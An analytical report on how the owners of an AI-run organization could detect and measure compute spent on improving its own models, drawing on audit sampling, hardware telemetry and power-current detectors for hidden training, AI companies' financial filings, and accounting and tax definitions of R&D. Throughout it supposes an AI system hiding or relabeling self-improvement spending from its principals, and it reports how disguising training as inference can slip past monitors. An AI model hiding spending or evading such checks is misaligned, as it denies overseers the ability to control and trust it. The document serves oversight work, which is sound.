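If 5 percent of hours are mislabeled, 60 random draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled job. If 1 percent are mislabeled, the auditor needs about 300 draws for the same chance. Both figures assume that the auditor recognizes a wrong tag on seeing the job and that the job is in the ledger. Because jobs could be missing, the ledger's totals also have to match the bills and the power use.

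An auditor can also rerun part of the declared work. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method for regenerating a sample of a model's outputs and comparing them with the originals. The organization has to disclose how its software picks each word and let the auditor set the random seed. Spot checks are cheap because generating a million tokens (words or pieces of words) costs only a few dollars. But the method only checks whether the declared model produced the text, so it can't distinguish an attempt generated for reinforcement learning from an answer to a customer.

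For training, the corresponding idea is the "training transcript", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. The developer saves snapshots of the model's parameters during training. An auditor who also has the training data can then rerun the steps between two snapshots and check whether the result matches. The paper also describes meters inside the chips that would record activity such as clock cycles, which could help verify the total even if the organization owns its hardware.

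If the organization rents its chips, the cloud provider has records that the organization didn't write. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that providers could classify workloads coarsely from data they already hold for billing, and could compare the results with customers' declarations. They added that more precise classification might require technical data from the cluster, and that earlier research on classification might not apply to the largest AI workloads. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification as unsolved, especially when customers try to avoid it.

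The size of a job is a particularly weak clue to whether it is training, an experiment or inference. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of using job size this way as low, because an operator can divide a large workload into smaller ones. A provider's records are therefore most useful for confirming how many chip-hours the organization bought, and classifying those hours requires other evidence.

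### Telling training from inference by its physical traces

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training runs from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine chip models, its classifier found 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other runs as training. The operator's own software supplies the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents the operator from altering them.

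Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a way to identify workloads without relying on the operator. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and used five-second recordings of the current to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the parameters, which inference lacks. When they disguised training as inference, their classifier missed a substantial part of the hardest cases until they added a rule to detect that step.

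A meter for a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results between chips about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Judging by small-scale experiments, the most effective disguise tested would require 93 to 267 percent more compute to train equally well. But the power data was simulated, and the detector would also react to other work with a similar rhythm.

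The newest method comes closest to checking a ledger, because it compares the chip's activity with what the operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one chip while it served a model or sat idle, then flagged any five-second window that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained hidden training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. In continuous use, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

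Those results come from one chip and one small model. A company that serves many models would have to supply recordings of every kind of work it declares. Someone would also have to make sure that the company wasn't training during the recordings, since the monitor would learn to accept any work they contained. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless non-AI work.

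Error rates like these would not distort an estimate of the training share very much. Suppose training really takes up 25 percent of an organization's chip-hours. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, a classifier would report

$$0.25 \times 0.989 + 0.75 \times 0.0306 \approx 0.27$$

or 27 percent, and principals who know the rates can correct for the difference. They would need to measure the rates on the organization's own workloads first.

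The greater problem is that even a classifier with no errors would misplace much of the self-improvement spending. In the reinforcement learning run for the larger Olmo 3 model, 20 of the 28 nodes only generated text. The classifier would correctly label their activity as inference, but principals who equated inference with serving customers would then record those nodes, 71 percent of the total, on the wrong line of the ledger. They would make the same mistake with inference that generates synthetic data or runs agents that write training code. Physical monitoring can test a claim that certain chips did no training, but somebody still has to trace the outputs to learn what the inference was for.

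An organization could make that easier by serving its customers from a separate set of chips. Principals could monitor those chips for training and check that their outputs go only to customers. Training data generated there, including old customer logs, would have to move to the training cluster, and network equipment could record the transfer. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar check on whether data flows between groups of chips only in the direction the operator declared. They expect it to need custom network equipment and are unsure how easily an operator could fool it. Separation would cost the delivery company money, because the chips it keeps for the morning rush could no longer train models at night.

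## What AI companies' published accounts show

Some AI companies have published enough of their accounts for outsiders to estimate how much compute they spend on research. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November, then filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

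### Anthropic's three cost lines

Anthropic doesn't publish an account of its compute use. According to Tom's Hardware, it also doesn't disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute between training, research and serving customers.

Anthropic publishes its spending under three main headings. Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and for research into new models, plus any use of Claude inside the company. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud companies and other partners take for reselling Claude. All three headings include some compute, so the accounts don't directly show what share of compute goes to research.

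Tom's Hardware estimated research compute by taking the total compute bill and subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Filed |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Filed |
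| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Estimate |

The bottom line is a minimum because both subtractions may be too large. Cost of revenue could include expenses other than compute. For free access in 2025, Tom's Hardware appears to have used the entire sales and marketing bill, which Hindustan Times reports as $120 million. If free access had cost nothing, the bottom line would have been $1.31 billion in 2025 and $6.57 billion in 2026. The estimate also covers only compute, so it leaves out researchers' pay.

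### The same spending against three totals

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. Whether its share rose or fell depends on the total:

| Training, research and internal use as a share of | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 52% | 66% |
| Operating costs | 36% | 35% |
| Revenue | 103% | 36% |

(Operating costs here are revenue plus the operating loss, which was $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).)

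The shares of compute and revenue moved in opposite directions because a third ratio connects them:

$$\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{all compute}} \times \frac{\text{all compute}}{\text{revenue}}$$

Research accounted for a larger share of compute spending, but total compute spending fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, which was a much bigger change.

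An AI-run organization whose revenue grew fifteenfold could spend five times as much on improving its own AI systems and truthfully report that this spending had fallen by two-thirds as a share of revenue. Its principals therefore need to see the dollar amount alongside any share.

The share of compute spent on research reflects Anthropic's choices during the period better than the share of revenue does, because the share of revenue depends much more on how many customers it attracted. The company links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. So by the first half of 2026, earlier decisions had fixed most of its compute, and Anthropic had left to decide how to divide the chips between customers and research.

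But research's share of compute can also rise because serving customers has become cheaper, as happened when the delivery company's experiments cut its inference costs. Anthropic's serving costs grew only 2.3-fold while its revenue grew 14-fold. If serving costs had kept pace with revenue, they would have reached about $14 billion, and the same research spending would have been about 28 percent of compute instead of 66 percent. Efficiency explains only part of the slower growth in serving costs. Tom's Hardware suggests that a shortage of chips also held them down.

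The share probably rose, but it might not have, because both estimates of research compute are minimums. For the share to have been 66 percent in 2025 as well, about 23 percent of that year's cost of revenue would have to have been something other than compute, even if free access had cost nothing. That is possible, but Tom's Hardware describes the cost of revenue simply as the cost of inference.

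Partner fees affect the other two shares. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee, which Anthropic counts as a sales and marketing cost. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. A company that left them out of its revenue would have reported research compute of at least 44 percent of revenue, compared with Anthropic's 36 percent. The fees also kept research compute's share of operating costs flat. Without sales and marketing costs, that share would have risen from about 38 to 43 percent.

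### Internal use inside the research line

The research line includes the compute that Anthropic's employees and agents use to run Claude for the company's own work. Some of that work improves Claude, but some must be ordinary business. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express (2026). That codebase presumably includes customer applications and billing software as well as training software.

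Unlike the delivery company's ledger, Anthropic's published figures combine the costs of writing product code and model research. If ordinary internal use made up a quarter of the research line in 2026, only about half of all compute would have gone to training and research.

Growth in ordinary internal use probably explains some of the rise in the share of compute, but not all of it. If there was no internal use in the first half of 2025, it would need to have reached $1.3 billion, or 22 percent of the research line, a year later to explain the entire rise. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so this would be at least $250,000 of compute per employee in six months. Office work could hardly use that much, though agents writing product code around the clock might.

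The line presumably includes safety research and evaluation too, so it is closer to the broad count of self-improvement spending than to the narrow one. It is wider than both because it also includes ordinary internal use. A principal who wanted the narrow count would have to ask Anthropic for a breakdown that it hasn't published.

This problem will get worse as organizations hand more work to AI. When employees do the accounts and write the product code, an organization pays for that work in wages. If AI systems take it over, the cost moves to internal inference. An AI-run organization that reported internal inference together with research, as Anthropic does, could report rising research costs even if its spending on better models stayed the same.

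### The third quarter

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, who cites the first amendment. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That was 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

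These reports don't split compute between research and serving customers, and the total doesn't allow a reliable guess. About half of the quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, went to the expensive short-term contracts. Assuming Anthropic divided the other $4.9 billion as it divided its compute in the first half, research took between about 33 percent of the quarter's compute, if all of the short-term compute served customers, and about 83 percent, if all of it went to research.

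Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price when customer demand exceeds the capacity it has already booked. The extra cost could be assigned to serving customers, because their demand prompted the purchase, or to training, because the company could have met that demand by training less. Unless Anthropic discloses how it assigns the cost, even a published split between the two for the quarter would be hard to interpret.

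In this quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, about 11 percent of its operating costs. The charges have nothing to do with compute, but they lower any share measured against those costs. Principals who use operating costs as their total can compare quarters more accurately if they first exclude items like this.

Timing can also distort a single quarter's figures. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Such a delay lowers training spending in one period and may raise it in the next. Principals would do better to look at several quarters together than to react to one.

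### OpenAI's estimated and reported figures

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on compute for inference. That puts research at roughly 71 percent of compute, slightly above Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026, though OpenAI was much smaller in 2024.

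More recent figures come from OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public in reporting that the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The article treats these numbers as reported rather than filed.

Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, but that doesn't show how OpenAI used the chips. The payments to Microsoft included about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue. The rest of the payments must have fallen under other headings, but not necessarily research.

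Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Combined with these accounts, that projection puts research compute at roughly 26 percent of OpenAI's costs and 69 percent of its revenue. The true shares could be quite different, because Epoch AI made the projection before the year ended and its estimate of Anthropic's 2025 expenses turned out to be too low.

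### Final training runs and everything before them

None of these figures separates the training of released models from the preceding experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made that split for three companies. They took OpenAI's figures from Epoch AI's earlier estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, they used documents the companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

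| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5bn | 9.6% | About $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | About $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | About $27m |

In this estimate, a final run is all the training that went into one released model, including pre-training and post-training. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimate doesn't give separate figures for these, so it can't be used to work out how much was spent on experiments alone.

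The two Chinese companies disclosed their total research compute but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore worked out the runs separately. They matched each company's spending with the models it released in a window one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model's training months before the release. They then took the number of operations used to train each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars:

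$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves. The 3600 converts seconds to hours.

A pre-training run of $10^{24}$ operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, would need about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.2 million.

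Neither utilization nor price is public, so Denain and Wu used ranges: 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training and fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at the cheap end of both ranges and $5.6 million at the expensive end. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges and reported the middle of the results. Each draw applied the same price and utilization to all the models, so a wrong guess about prices would not average out across them.

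The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If the true value is near the bottom of those ranges, final runs that relied heavily on reinforcement learning cost much more than the main text implies.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one product, its Hailuo video model. Denain and Wu estimated that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share of research compute spent on final training runs from 22.6 percent to 12.2 percent (range 6.4 to 23.5 percent). But 12.2 percent is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final training from the numerator and left the research for it in the denominator.

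Z.ai's figure of 12.3 percent for final runs may be too high. The company reported what it paid outside suppliers for research compute, but not the cost of research on hardware it owned. Including that cost would lower the percentage.

These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Chips in a final run stay busy, while chips used for experiments often wait between jobs or run code that fails. If final runs take 10 percent of the money and achieve 30 percent utilization, while everything else achieves 15 percent, the final runs perform about 18 percent of the operations. Even so, most research compute at all three companies went to something other than training the models they released. At the shares in the table, total research compute cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs.

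Denain and Wu also suggest that the shares differ because a company at the frontier has to find out which methods work, while a company behind it can copy them and spend more of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this explanation. Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data cover only three companies and have wide error ranges.

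If it is right, principals could learn more from the mix of research spending than from the total alone. The delivery company spent $10 million on its general training run and $6 million on experiments, so the run took 63 percent of the combined amount. A delivery company that follows published methods might well have a similar split. If it began spending several times as much on experiments as on training runs, its owners should ask why it had started searching for new methods. They should also look for payments to other AI developers, because an organization that trains on a rival's outputs may record part of the cost as an ordinary software subscription.

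### Why these shares are no norm for other organizations

All of these companies are human-run, and all of them sell models. Their shares are no norm for a delivery company or a ministry.

When a company sells AI models, improving them is product development. Anthropic and its selling shareholders planned to raise up to $90.4 billion from a share offering and a private placement, and Observer reports that the new capital would help finance Claude's development. Investors who buy those shares are paying for more capable models, so much of Anthropic's self-improvement spending is also what its principals asked for. This is less true of a delivery company, whose customers want parcels, or a benefits ministry, whose legislature wants it to pay benefits.

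The delivery company could not match Anthropic's share. If it spent 66 percent of its $70 million compute budget on its own models, it would have about $24 million left for planning routes and answering customers, which cost $40 million. A ministry funded from taxes has no sales, so it could not calculate a share of revenue.

The published accounts still help in judging evidence of drift at an AI-run company that sells models. People set the budgets at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies appear to have spent around two-thirds of their compute or more on research in at least one period. A high share is evidently common in this business even when no AI system controls the budget. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help to improve their successors. If an AI-run developer showed the same share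 of compute, its principals should therefore raise their estimate of drift only slightly, though the same share at a delivery company would need a different explanation.

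## How law, accounting and statistics define research and development

Companies such as Anthropic report research and development under definitions that accountants, tax authorities and statisticians settled before large language models existed. The principals of an AI-run organization could save work by borrowing one of these definitions, since auditors know how to apply them and large companies already keep the records. But nobody wrote these definitions to find out whether an organization was spending on itself. Statisticians wanted to measure how much research a country does, accountants wanted to decide when a cost should reduce a company's profit, and tax authorities wanted to decide how much tax relief a company deserves.

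### The five criteria in the Frascati Manual

Statistical offices collect research figures using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its manual defines research and development as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge or to devise new applications of it. An activity must meet five criteria at once:

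- Novel: in a business, it aims at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering don't qualify.
- Creative: it pursues original ideas that aren't obvious, so routine changes don't qualify.
- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the outset what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
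- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the results, including negative ones.

The manual divides this work into three types. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, and applied research seeks it for a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more, to create new products and processes or improve existing ones.

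Most work on AI models would be experimental development at best, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual. Under the draft, preparing data counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project. Evaluation counts if the project needs it and it resolves the right kind of uncertainty. Monitoring and maintaining a released model almost never count. The OECD has since published a final version as complementary guidance, which also covers machine learning.

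These criteria could exclude most of what the delivery company's owners want to see. The company's $10 million general training run isn't novel if it follows published methods, no matter how much it improves the company's models.

The creative criterion is a bigger obstacle because the *Frascati Manual* treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every research project to have the contribution of a researcher. The OECD's draft annex proposes survey wording under which a company must have at least one individual who plans or manages research before it can report any. On a literal reading, an organization that handed all its research to AI agents would report none, and this is the case that principals care about most. Statisticians wrote these rules for laboratories staffed by people and may well change them.

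The draft annex also warns that automation could turn developing machine-learning models into routine work, which might then no longer count as research. An organization that automated the improvement of its own models could therefore report falling research spending while those models improved faster than before.

### When accountants call a cost research

A company can expense a cost, subtracting it from profit at once, or capitalize it, recording an asset and spreading the cost over the years the asset is used.

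The US standard, ASC 730, covers work aimed at developing or significantly improving a product, service, process or technique, whether for sale or for the company's own use, as O'Reilly's *ASC 730 Research and Development* sets out. Companies generally expense these costs because the future benefits are uncertain, according to *Wiley GAAP*, a reference work on US accounting. ASC 730 is more useful to principals than its purpose suggests because it includes work for the company's own use. For example, it covers a delivery company's work on a better route-planning model, since the model is a process the company uses itself.

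The accounting firm Crowe notes that US accounting has no standard written for AI, so several older software rules apply alongside ASC 730. According to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026), a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers counts as internal-use software, even if they pay for it. The developer expenses the model's costs until management has committed the funds and the project will probably be completed, and then capitalizes the direct costs. (A 2025 amendment removed the condition that the preliminary stage of the project be complete.) Many developers of internal-use software record the expensed costs as research and development.

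The asset excludes indirect costs, including fees for computing capacity that isn't dedicated to the project. So two companies could report identical training runs differently. One that trains on a shared pool of chips would expense the compute, while one that rents a separate cluster for the run might have to capitalize it.

The international accounting standard IAS 38 separates a research phase from a development phase. Companies expense all spending in the research phase. They must record development spending as an asset once they can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and that they intend to finish it and use or sell the result. IFRS Library's *IAS 38* (2025) lists the conditions. In *Capitalisation of AI tools*, the accounting firm PKF expects AI projects to have longer research phases than other intangible assets because success is harder to demonstrate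 early.

The boundary between the phases can greatly change the self-improvement share. Suppose the delivery company assigns its general training run to the development phase and spreads the $10 million cost over four years. This quarter's expenses then include only about $0.6 million of it. The narrow count of self-improvement spending falls from $20 million to $10.6 million, and its share of expenses falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent. Spreading the cost makes sense for chips, which will do other work in later quarters, but a training run uses its compute this quarter, so principals should count its full cost this quarter.

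The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IAS 38, is reviewing its rules on intangible assets. In November 2025 it asked whether investors find the distinction between capitalized development and research expenses helpful, unhelpful or of little interest, and whether they want more information about data and cloud computing. The answers could make company accounts more useful to principals, but for now the line between the research and development phases mainly shows how confident a company is that a project will pay off.

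### Tax relief in the United States and Britain

US tax law treats domestic and foreign research differently. Section 174A, which Congress added in July 2025, lets businesses deduct domestic research costs immediately. It applies to tax years that begin after 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. Under the older section 174, companies still have to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, Mondaq reported in 2026.

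Section 174A treats software development as research whether or not it is novel, as PolicyRisk's *§174A Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures* shows. It is therefore the broadest of these definitions for an AI developer. It would probably cover both the delivery company's general training run and the code for its parcel-tracking page.

Section 41 offers a credit, which reduces the tax bill itself, for a narrower set of costs. The work must rely on science or engineering and use a process of experimentation to develop a new or improved product or process. Adapting an existing product to one customer's needs doesn't qualify. The credit covers wages, supplies, contract research and rented computers, but not equipment that a company depreciates. A company can therefore include the cost of renting chips in its claim, but not the cost of buying them.

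UK tax relief for research and development depends on whether the work helps to resolve scientific or technological uncertainty. According to the *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual* published by HMRC, the UK tax authority, the relief has covered data licences and cloud computing since April 2023, but only when companies use them in activities that contribute directly to resolving that uncertainty. Part 13 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009 restricts relief where the company may pass the data to third parties for purposes beyond the research. If a company uses the same data or cloud service for several purposes, HMRC accepts a reasonable division of the cost.

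When the UK government consulted on this change in 2020, it declined to reconsider the "internationally agreed definition" of research. It widened the list of costs that could qualify but did not change the test for which activities qualify.

### Data and AI in the national accounts

National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product, treat research as investment, so a training run can raise a country's recorded investment even as it lowers the company's reported profit.

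The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these accounts, adds data to the list of assets. But according to the OECD, there is still no standard definition of AI investment as a separate category. Statisticians have to look for it within computer equipment, software and databases, and research. Countries also take time to adopt a new edition. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024*, for example, lists software, databases and research, but not raw data, as captured in the published accounts.

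*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, estimates AI investment in the European Union without a dedicated statistical category. It takes official totals for skills, research, data and equipment, and other intellectual property, and multiplies each by an estimated "AI intensity". This method suits the EU, which has no ledger of compute use, but for a single organization it would replace a measurable quantity with an assumption.

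For principals' purposes, the 2025 rules also count too much data as investment. The delivery company's customer records could qualify even if no model ever trained on them.

### Six AI activities under six definitions

The table applies each definition to a US or British developer that rents its compute and wants a model more capable than any in its industry. "Disputed" means the answer depends on details of the project, or on a question of interpretation that no official guidance has settled. The ASC 730 column includes the related software rules.

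| Activity | Frascati | ASC 730 | IAS 38 | Section 174A | Section 41 | UK relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Disputed | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning after it | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Disputed | Counts |
| Routine fine-tuning for one customer | No | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Data licensing | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Counts |
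| Evaluation before release | Disputed | Counts | Counts | Counts | Disputed | Disputed |
| Internal agents that do research | Disputed | Counts | Counts | Counts | Disputed | Disputed |

Official guidance on AI supports only some of these entries. The rest apply general wording to work that its drafters hadn't seen.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning have the strongest claim to count as research and development, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a frontier model will be able to do. The OECD's draft annex describes the nearest official example, a hypothetical case that Australia's government wrote for its research tax incentive. In it, a company develops a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data, repeatedly training it on different variables and testing its accuracy. Experts couldn't have said in advance which combination of variables would work,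 so the company can register the training as core research.

That company was training a small, specialized model. A large pre-training run is less clearly an experiment, because its developer may have already settled the open questions in cheaper trials. The section 41 entries for training are therefore disputed, although Boast AI, which sells help with tax credits, says that training novel models often meets the test.

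Routine fine-tuning for one customer mostly does not count as research and development. The *Frascati Manual* excludes customizing a product unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. According to KPMG, US accounting treats the cost of software that a company builds for someone else under contract as a cost of fulfilling the contract. Section 174A may be an exception because its wording on software is so broad.

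The rules differ most on data licensing. KPMG interprets US rules to mean that a company expenses licensed data as research if it will use the data for only one research project. If the data has another use, the company records it as an asset and charges only part of the cost to research as it writes the asset down. IAS 38 would normally treat the licence as a purchased asset rather than as research. British tax relief lists data licences, while the US section 41 credit has no category for them.

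Whether evaluating a model counts as research and development depends on what the developer does with the results. According to the OECD's draft annex, HMRC's guidance on software counts testing that feeds back into development and excludes testing that only confirms a finished product works. A safety test looks like research if the developer trains the model further after a failure, but not if the test serves only to produce a certificate for customers.

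Accounting and tax rules accommodate research agents more easily than the *Frascati Manual* does, because most of them depend on the activity and its cost rather than on who did it. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* already discusses when companies should capitalize the cost of AI tools that plan, write and test code with little human help. British tax relief is less certain, because HMRC asks whether a competent professional could readily work out the solution, and it is unclear how that test applies when an agent can solve a problem that the professional cannot.

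### Why none of these measures self-improvement

Research spending includes work that doesn't make any AI system more capable. Suppose the delivery company pays engineers $3 million from its vehicles-and-staff line to design a new kind of parcel locker. If the design is original and might fail, the work counts as research under nearly every definition in the table. The owners probably want more of this work, and it adds nothing to self-improvement spending.

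These definitions also leave out ways of gaining capability that involve no research. Retraining a model on a larger dataset by a known method may be routine, but it can still make the model more capable. Renting a stronger model from a vendor counts as a purchase, and so, usually, does buying chips. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains that a company capitalizes an asset that has an alternative future use, and chips can always be used to serve customers. An organization that grew only by running more copies of its current model would record almost no research.

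The delivery company's narrow count is $20 million, but under a literal reading of Frascati its model research is zero, because no human researchers work on its models. Section 174A could cover the whole broad count of $30 million, plus the company's spending on ordinary software. The research intensity figures that companies and countries publish depend on the same choices about what to count.

Some organizations, including Amazon in its US financial reports, don't identify research and development separately. According to the OECD's draft annex, Amazon told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its teams research, design, develop and maintain products simultaneously, so any dividing line would be "imprecise". An AI-run organization could honestly give its principals the same answer, and they still wouldn't know what share of its compute and capital it spends on improving its own AI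 systems.

A company that claims tax relief also has a different incentive from an organization that wants to hide self-improvement. The company wants as much of its spending as possible to count as research, so tax authorities make it prove each claim and disallow what it can't document. The same strict rules would help the organization keep its reported share low, because spending it didn't document wouldn't count.

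Companies relabel research spending when it saves them money. From 2022 to 2024, US law made them deduct domestic research costs over five years, while they could still deduct ordinary business expenses immediately. A company that spent $10 million on research could deduct only about $2 million of it in a full year. According to the tax adviser Swanson Reed, taxpayers responded by trying to reclassify research as ordinary expense. This is an adviser's account rather than a statistical finding, though it fits the incentive. These taxpayers had no need to hide anything from their owners, so principals should expect at least as much relabeling from an AI system that does need to hide its spending from them.

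### Tests and records worth borrowing

The most useful test for principals comes from the accounting rules on retraining. When a company retrains a model it sells, KPMG asks whether the work gives the software new abilities or only keeps it doing its existing tasks with current data. US accountants treat the first as an enhancement and the second as maintenance. This is close to the distinction principals want, and it applies even if the work isn't novel or no human is involved.

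Suppose the delivery company retrains its route planner every week to include road closures. This keeps the planner useful, so it counts as a cost of deliveries. If the planner also learns to negotiate with suppliers during one week's retraining, the company should record the extra training as self-improvement. The test requires measuring the planner's abilities before and after training, because a description of the training may leave out a new ability. The test misses gains in speed or accuracy at existing tasks, so principals should ask about those separately.

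The uncertainty test is also worth keeping, as a second tag rather than a condition for counting. Before a job starts, the organization would record whether a competent outsider could predict its result, cost and duration. A predictable training run would still count as self-improvement, but the tag would separate work that applies known methods from work that searches for new ones. The organization's own agents cannot serve as the outsider, because their idea of what is predictable will change as they improve.

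Research rules also require good record-keeping. The *Frascati Manual* expects a project to have an identified purpose, a source of funding, and records of what people did and found. Australia's hypothetical company records its decisions, activities and spending, and uses these records at the end of the year to judge which activities qualify. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, advises companies to track what their AI systems consume by project phase and type of activity, because the accounting differs by phase. With records like these, principals could compare what an agent expected from an experiment with what the agent did next. The records should include failed experiments, because they cost money and show what the organization was trying to achieve.

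Principals should, however, reverse the tax authority's burden of proof and count compute spent on models as self-improvement unless the organization shows that it isn't. A tax authority counts spending as research only if the company shows that it is. Suppose the delivery company has no usable records for its $4 million of internal agents. The tax authority's rule would cut the narrow count from $20 million to $16 million. The reversed rule would keep it at $20 million, so the company would gain nothing by losing its records.

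Laws that regulate AI models by the cost or compute of their development are a closer precedent than tax relief, because a developer near a threshold gains by counting less of its spending or compute. A 2025 US export rule set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute. Under these laws, the count covers only a single model, whereas principals need a total for the whole organization, including agents, experiments and models it never released.

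## Costs that improve both customer products and the organization's own models

The delivery company's narrow count includes all $10 million of its general training run, which improves both the planner that chooses routes for customers' parcels and the models that manage the company. Improving the planner is part of what the owners are paying for, as is the fine-tuning on route data, which the narrow count leaves out. So the narrow share of 20 percent is too high, and the owners need a way to work out by how much.

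### Joint costs and the split-off point

A joint cost produces two or more benefits and can't be traced to any one of them. The usual example is a steer, which a packing house buys once and sells as beef and hide. The split-off point is where the products become separate. Costs after that point are easy to assign. Tanning, for example, is a cost of the hide alone. For the delivery company, the split-off point is the end of the general training run. The further $8 million it spends on fine-tuning with route data is entirely a cost of the planner.

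Common overheads, such as building security or the chip scheduler, also serve several departments, but an accountant can usually divide them by a sensible measure of each department's use, such as floor space or chip-hours. Joint costs are harder to divide because they may not depend on how much the company uses each product. The textbook publisher OpenStax points out that dropping one joint product doesn't always reduce the joint cost. For example, a packing house that stops selling hides still has to pay for the whole steer.

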